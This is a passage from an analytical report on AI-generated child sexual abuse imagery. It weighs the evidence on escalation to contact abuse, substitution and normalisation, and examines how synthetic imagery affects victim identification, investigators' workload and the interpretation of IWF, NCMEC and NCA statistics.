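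This evidence helps explain two statements from 2026 that seem to conflict. In February the National Crime Agency and police leads said, without naming a study, that there was "increasing evidence" demonstrating the link between viewing and contact abuse. In July Karsna and Cain reported a "notable lack of research" on what leads someone with a sexual interest in children to act on it. If "link" means that the same people do both, the police are right that the evidence is increasing, because Baskurt and colleagues drew on more than twice as many studies as Seto and colleagues did in 2011. But the extra research gives the police little support if they mean that one behaviour leads to the other. Its clearest new result is that men with only image offences are seldom caught later for contact abuse.

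### Whether images and groups make abuse seem acceptable

In its paper on offenders, the US Department of Justice describes normalisation as what happens when a person joins a community of like-minded people who persuade him that crimes against children are less harmful than they are. Biggar likewise spoke of the groups that share and discuss abuse imagery as well as the imagery itself.

The Finnish survey offers some support. Of respondents who were in touch with other users every month, 72% had sought contact with a child, compared with 34% of those who had never been in touch with other users. The association held after adjustment for other factors, but it did not rise steadily with frequency, as the figure for those in touch every week was only 46%. People may also get in touch with other users because they already want to approach children.

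The fullest argument about AI is in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), which draws on research suggesting that people who view abuse imagery seldom defend abuse outright and more often play down the harm. Viewers of AI-generated imagery have a ready excuse, because they can say that no child was involved. In a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a UK charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 40% of adults either thought AI-generated abuse imagery was legal or were not sure.

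This account of how normalisation might work is plausible but largely theoretical. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence directly connects beliefs that minimise harm with the risk of offending.

Sources also disagree about whether exposure changes what people want to see. In *Crossing the Line*, de Roos and Willkomm (2026) suggest that growth in image offending may be due more to people moving from mainstream to extreme pornography than to a rise in sexual interest in children. They surveyed 228 men about their viewing and found that escalation was disproportionately common in the more extreme and niche categories. The US Department of Justice would say that such men were seeking out what they had always wanted. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it questioned the men only once, and it covered pornography, not contact abuse.

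### Whether synthetic imagery could prevent abuse

Some people argue, contrary to Biggar, that synthetic imagery could reduce harm. Viewers might use it in place of recordings of real children, which would lower demand for new ones, or people who would otherwise abuse a child might use it instead. In 2018, before the current generation of AI tools, the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested that material made without any real child may not be inherently harmful and could sometimes prevent offences.

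The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond and colleagues. The country legalised pornography after the fall of communism and for years did not ban possession of child abuse imagery. Reported child sexual abuse rose briefly and then fell. Diamond speculated that potential offenders had used images instead of committing abuse, according to Time's *Study: Making Pornography More Accessible May Curb Child Abuse*, which noted similar trends in Japan and Denmark.

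The study has serious weaknesses as evidence for substitution. It compares national totals, so it cannot show that the people who viewed images were the ones who refrained from abuse. The law changed while much else in the country was changing, including the police and people's willingness to report crimes. Adult pornography also became available and may account for any effect. The child abuse imagery of the time mostly recorded real abuse, so any calculation of harm should include its victims.

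Still, if viewing greatly increased the risk of contact abuse, one might have expected reported abuse to rise and stay high. The Czech figures are weak evidence against a large effect, but they don't help determine whether there is a small one.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that AI-generated imagery is nothing like a controlled substitute. Doctors can prescribe a drug in measured doses, but people use this material alone, without limit, and can tailor it to increasingly extreme fantasies. They leave room for research into whether carefully controlled synthetic material, unconnected to real children, could help certain people avoid offending, but they place the burden of proof on those who call the imagery harmless. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to permit, but evidence that the imagery causes contact abuse is still missing.

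The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (March 2026) goes further, stating that there is no evidence that AI-generated imagery reduces harm. This is true, though hardly anyone has studied the question. The charity also quotes Megan, a survivor, who fears that manipulated images could give the false impression that she had enjoyed her abuse. Hers is the stronger objection, because imagery that depicts a real child harms that child whatever viewers go on to do, even if it replaces something worse.

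Others who work with victims and offenders expect escalation. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (2023), a study of newspaper reports, quotes the director of a support centre for survivors, who saw a "very real" link between viewing and abuse even when the images were cartoons. A prosecutor in another case argued that cartoon material could encourage offending by normalising it, and that offenders could use it to groom children. Both were drawing on cases that had already gone wrong, and someone who viewed such material but never harmed a child would be unlikely to come to their attention.

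### Evidence on AI-generated imagery itself

Nearly all the research above concerns real imagery. The samples that Baskurt and colleagues pooled end in 2021, before AI image generators were in wide use. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, reports a search for studies published between January 2010 and March 2024. All 33 studies found were about using AI to detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use AI. The NCA therefore had no body of research on AI-generated imagery to draw on when Biggar spoke in 2023, and its judgement must have relied on research into real imagery, casework or both.

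Individual cases offer conflicting evidence. One man in the newspaper study had more than 30,000 images, all computer-generated or cartoons, and said he could see himself going on to abuse children. The BBC's *Offenders confused about ethics of AI child sex abuse* describes a 43-year-old IT worker, arrested for making AI images, who denied any attraction to children and said he would never view images of real children. He may have been sincere, or he may have been making an excuse.

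The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, whose helpline he contacted, told the BBC that AI images were acting as a gateway. In January 2026 it said the number of people it saw using AI to view or make abuse imagery had doubled in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. The charity is well placed to notice new patterns, but people who ring a helpline are often worried about their behaviour or already under arrest, and the doubling does not measure how many go on to commit contact abuse.

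Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) observe a different group, users of dark web forums, and report that they share AI-generated imagery alongside real material, praise its realism and discuss making images of children they know. IPPPRI, a policing research institute at Anglia Ruskin University, also studied forum conversations and found members encouraging one another to produce AI imagery while continuing to share real material. In an earlier IWF report, quoted by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, some users described AI images as an intended "gateway" to real ones for people who had not yet offended.

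These observations count against the idea that AI-generated imagery has replaced real imagery, at least in those forums. They also show groups doing what the normalisation claim describes. But analysts see only what members choose to post, which may include boasting, and they miss people who read without posting or have left. They usually cannot tell who has abused a child, or what anyone would have done without AI. They also cannot conclude that members succeed in drawing others in just because they intend to.

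The IWF nevertheless states in its summary that AI-generated imagery "increases the risk of contact offending". In the body of the report, it writes only that such imagery "may increase the risk of escalation", citing Ó Ciardha and colleagues and the Finnish surveys. It overstates one of those surveys. Protect Children says in its own summary that 44% of respondents had thought about seeking contact with a child online after watching abuse imagery. The IWF presents this as a causal link, writing that viewing "made them think" about it.

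Ó Ciardha and colleagues draw on the same Finnish research and on the IWF's earlier reports. The two publications agree about escalation largely because they share sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

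## How AI-generated imagery affects victim identification and investigators' workload

In 2023, Biggar predicted that AI would make it harder for police to identify real children. Officers could search for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a real child as fake. Synthetic imagery could also slow down every case by adding to an already long queue. The published figures provide far more information about the queue than about mistakes.

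### From a company's report to a police force

Many cases begin when a technology company finds suspected abuse material on its service. US law requires American companies to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 77% of them about users outside the United States, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Reports that appear to concern the UK go to the NCA's referrals bureau, which passes cases to police forces.

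Companies rarely say whether the material they report is synthetic. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the material they find without systematically trying to determine whether it is AI-generated, so NCMEC and the police have to do so. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC staff marked more than 158,000.

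NCMEC's software compares the files companies submit with ones its analysts have already labelled, using hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. This saves a lot of work, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos submitted in 2025 were unique. A newly generated image has no match, so an analyst has to assess it. Once its hash is stored, the software can recognise later copies, as it does with photographs. The extra work at this stage depends mainly on how many new images people generate, not on how widely they share them.

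Analysts also estimate the age of any child shown and alert police to the most urgent cases. NCMEC did this for over 53,000 reports in 2025, including some in which a child was in immediate danger. A realistic synthetic image can look as urgent as a photograph.

AI-generated imagery has little effect on how UK officers grade material by severity, from Category A down to Category C. The law treats realistic AI-generated images like photographs, so officers can grade them and bring charges without first proving how someone made them. The difficulty comes when officers must decide whether an unknown child is at risk, and then identify and locate that child.

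The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reports that its experts can often recognise some AI imagery as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event shown never happened. Its analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but by 2025 this was no longer a reliable guide, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Checking whether a child in an image is real takes time, but skipping the check is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police have new images of 1,000 unidentified children, of whom 50 are synthetic, and officers can tell the difference by eye 95% of the time. If they dropped every child who looked synthetic, they would correctly drop about 48 of the 50, but also about 48 of the 950 real children, so about half of the children they stopped looking for would be real. When most of the children are real, even a fairly accurate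 judgement by eye is a poor reason to abandon a search.

### Whether there is a child to find

Unless the child in an image is wholly synthetic, there is a real child to identify. Time spent searching for a synthetic child is wasted, but investigating the person who made or shared the image may still be worthwhile, because some of these offenders may have access to real children. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group distributing entirely AI-generated abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests.

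An altered photograph shows a real child who may need help. In the school blackmail case that the National Crime Agency cited in July 2026, the school presumably had little trouble recognising its pupils. The remaining work was to protect them, trace the blackmailers and stop the images from spreading. The IWF helped to block uploads.

Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves and ask for their removal through Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving imagery that the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports included illegal imagery, compared with 221 in 2025. "Fake" is the child's own description and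 includes editing without AI, so these are not counts of AI-generated images.

Other altered photographs could be much harder to trace, particularly if a stranger copied them from a social media account in another country. It would be a serious mistake to dismiss these images as "only AI". NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to the child.

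New AI-generated imagery of a known victim can also mislead investigators. Someone she trusted abused a survivor the IWF calls "Olivia" between the ages of three and eight, and offenders have since trained AI models on the recordings. She is now in her 20s, but an investigator who did not recognise her in the new imagery might search for a young child in need of rescue. Good records of known victims can prevent such searches, but they do not stop the harm to her.

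The IWF's totals for AI-generated imagery combine all these cases, so it is impossible to tell from them how often police might end up searching for someone who does not exist.

### Defendants who say that genuine evidence is fake

Because of AI, someone accused of abusing a child could also claim that genuine video evidence is synthetic, a tactic known as the "deepfake defence". The Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are limited so far in cases about abuse imagery, although courts already face disputes over synthetic media. The foundation cites no UK example. YJLC tells youth justice lawyers that law enforcement is beginning to encounter the defence. It expects authenticity to become a central question and advises lawyers to involve experts early.

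Claiming that images are AI-generated helps a defendant less in the UK than in countries where synthetic imagery is legal, because the images would still be illegal. The claim could matter more in a contact abuse case, because prosecutors would have to prove that the events in the recording took place. They might have other evidence, such as the child's account, but answering the claim would still take time.

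### How much AI-generated imagery the IWF finds

In 2025 IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. They found these in 491 reports, up from 193, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The totals for all abuse material, including those in the Internet Watch Foundation's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report*, put these numbers in proportion:

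| Confirmed by the IWF in 2025 | AI-generated | All | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |
| Still images | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1.0% |
| Reports | 491 | 311,610 | 0.2% |

The units match within each row. The video comparison comes directly from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, which gives both numbers as counts of criminal videos.

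The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It links the increase to the release of better video models, but says the total also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. According to its *Analysis of Video Severity*, the IWF reviewed more video of every kind in 2025, which contributed to a 50% rise in all confirmed abuse videos. The extra reviewing is unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase on its own, but it makes the exact multiple less meaningful.

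The number of AI-generated still images, by contrast, fell by about a third in 2025, from the roughly 7,000 implied for 2024 by the IWF's two-year total. Analysts suspect that some creators had switched to video. The number then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, a figure slightly lower than the 4,586 that the IWF published earlier. The increase is real, but it is measured against an unusually low year.

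The IWF also rated AI-generated videos as more severe, placing 65% of them in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. This could change which cases police handle first, since NCMEC's labels flag violence and very young children to help officers set priorities. A synthetic video might then move ahead of a less severe recording of a real child. The pattern for still images was mixed. AI-generated images were more likely than others to be in Category A (23% against 15%), but also in Category C, the least severe (64% against 50%).

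All these figures count only the material that analysts found and recognised as AI-generated. Analysts label material as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI or if its creator has left information about how they made it, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026). As the imagery becomes more realistic, analysts are likely to record more of it as photographs. The IWF acknowledges that the true number may be higher and warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

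### What lies behind NCMEC's 1.5 million AI reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but only a small fraction of the 2025 reports clearly concerned AI-generated abuse imagery.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's checks of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
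| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, with no prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

Amazon had scanned public web content before using it to train its models, which resulted in 1,098,047 reports. When its staff later reviewed them, they found 99.6% were false positives. The company withdrew those and confirmed 4,376 cases of abuse material. Without the withdrawn reports, NCMEC's total would be about 400,000.

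None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated imagery, but for six months in 2025 and 2026, journalists and politicians took them as evidence of large amounts of it. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the legal scholar Pfefferkorn blamed much of the confusion on a single "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form, which companies ticked for anything from synthetic images to old photographs in training data. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on clearer reporting systems and that Amazon had supplied very little detail.

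The same ambiguity affects an earlier statistic. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Online Surges Amid Rapid Tech Change* states that AI-generated abuse material rose by more than 1,300% in a year. The figure is based on NCMEC's AI-linked reports, which increased from 4,700 to 67,000, so it measures reports rather than the amount of material. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. If the division ticked the AI box on all of them, they made up almost half of that year's AI-linked reports.

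NCMEC gives a more useful figure of 182,000 reports in 2025 about people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI imagery. About 145,000 of these reports included no prompt, so it is uncertain what the user was trying to do.

### How much of the NCA's rising workload is due to AI

The National Crime Agency (NCA)'s referrals bureau received over 92,000 referrals from online platforms in 2025, up 31% in two years, according to the agency's *SOC Online*. That is about 1,770 a week, and Biggar said in March 2026 that the rate had since reached 2,000. By then, police and the NCA together were making about 1,000 arrests a month, up from about 800 in 2023. Each arrest can give officers more devices to search.

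Biggar said AI "adds complexity and volume", but he did not say how much. NCMEC's figures allow a rough estimate. Excluding Amazon's training-data reports, the 182,000 reports about AI imagery were 0.9% of everything NCMEC received in 2025. If the UK's share had the same mix, about 800 of the NCA's 92,000 referrals would have concerned AI imagery. Adding every report in which the role of AI was unclear would bring that to about 1,400. Total referrals rose by roughly 22,000 in two years, so AI imagery would explain only a small part of the increase.

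This estimate leaves out AI imagery that nobody recognised as AI-generated, and the UK's mix may differ from the global one, but the IWF's figures are consistent with it. In *SOC Online*, the National Crime Agency writes that AI-generated imagery contributed to a rise in the IWF's confirmed reports from 291,730 in 2024 to 312,030 in 2025. It did contribute, but reports containing recognised AI imagery grew by only 298, about 1.5% of the increase.

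Causes other than AI are easier to see in the rise in reports. In the last three quarters of 2025 CEOP received about 500 reports a month, a 50% increase that the National Crime Agency attributes primarily to grooming and to sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share sexual images unless the victim pays. In the United States, a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse imagery. In 2025, NCMEC's reports of enticement rose by 158% and its reports of trafficking by 323%. AI may have played some part in these crimes too, since blackmailers can use it to make the images they threaten to publish. Report Remove received more sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

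Police forces were also under pressure before AI image generators became common. An inspection published by Justice Inspectorates found that the NCA sent forces more than 20,000 image-related cases in 2021, over twice as many as four years earlier. Referrals from the NCA to forces in England and Wales rose from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse*. The two inspections may have counted cases differently, so these figures do not show that numbers fell after 2021.

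### Investigators' time and tools for sorting images

A small share of referrals could still take up much of investigators' time. Software can quickly process thousands of previously seen files, while officers might spend days trying to identify one child. AI-generated images are also likely to be more common among new files than among all files, because so many of the rest are copies. The 1% estimate therefore does not show how many hours investigators spend on AI imagery.

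The Internet Watch Foundation says that distinguishing synthetic from photographic abuse imagery "consumes significant time and resources" and delays help for children in immediate danger. It does not quantify the hours or delays, and for this point it cites Our Rescue, an anti-trafficking organisation, rather than police records. The NCA's 2026 statements contain no figures either. To measure this, police would need to record how long they spent on each unidentified child before concluding that the child was synthetic, and whether that delayed work on a real child's case.

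Inspectors have documented delays with causes other than AI-generated imagery. They found that some investigators were handling up to 54 active cases at once, and that some forces often took too long to examine seized devices, sometimes leaving children without adequate protection for months. Adding even a modest number of difficult synthetic images to this existing backlog could do harm.

AI could also help to shorten it. Software can pick out likely abuse images on a seized device and show an officer the most urgent ones first. The Australian Institute of Criminology's review showed that researchers have studied such uses for years. But inspectors found that police forces in England and Wales used technology inconsistently, including to decide which devices to examine first.

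In February 2026 the National Crime Agency and police leads promised forces a secure platform from the Tackling Organised Exploitation programme within 12 months. They said it had already proved it could speed up investigations and free up frontline staff, but they did not say by how much, or whether it uses AI to sort images. A tool that sorts images by severity would still leave officers to determine whether the child shown is real, which is harder.
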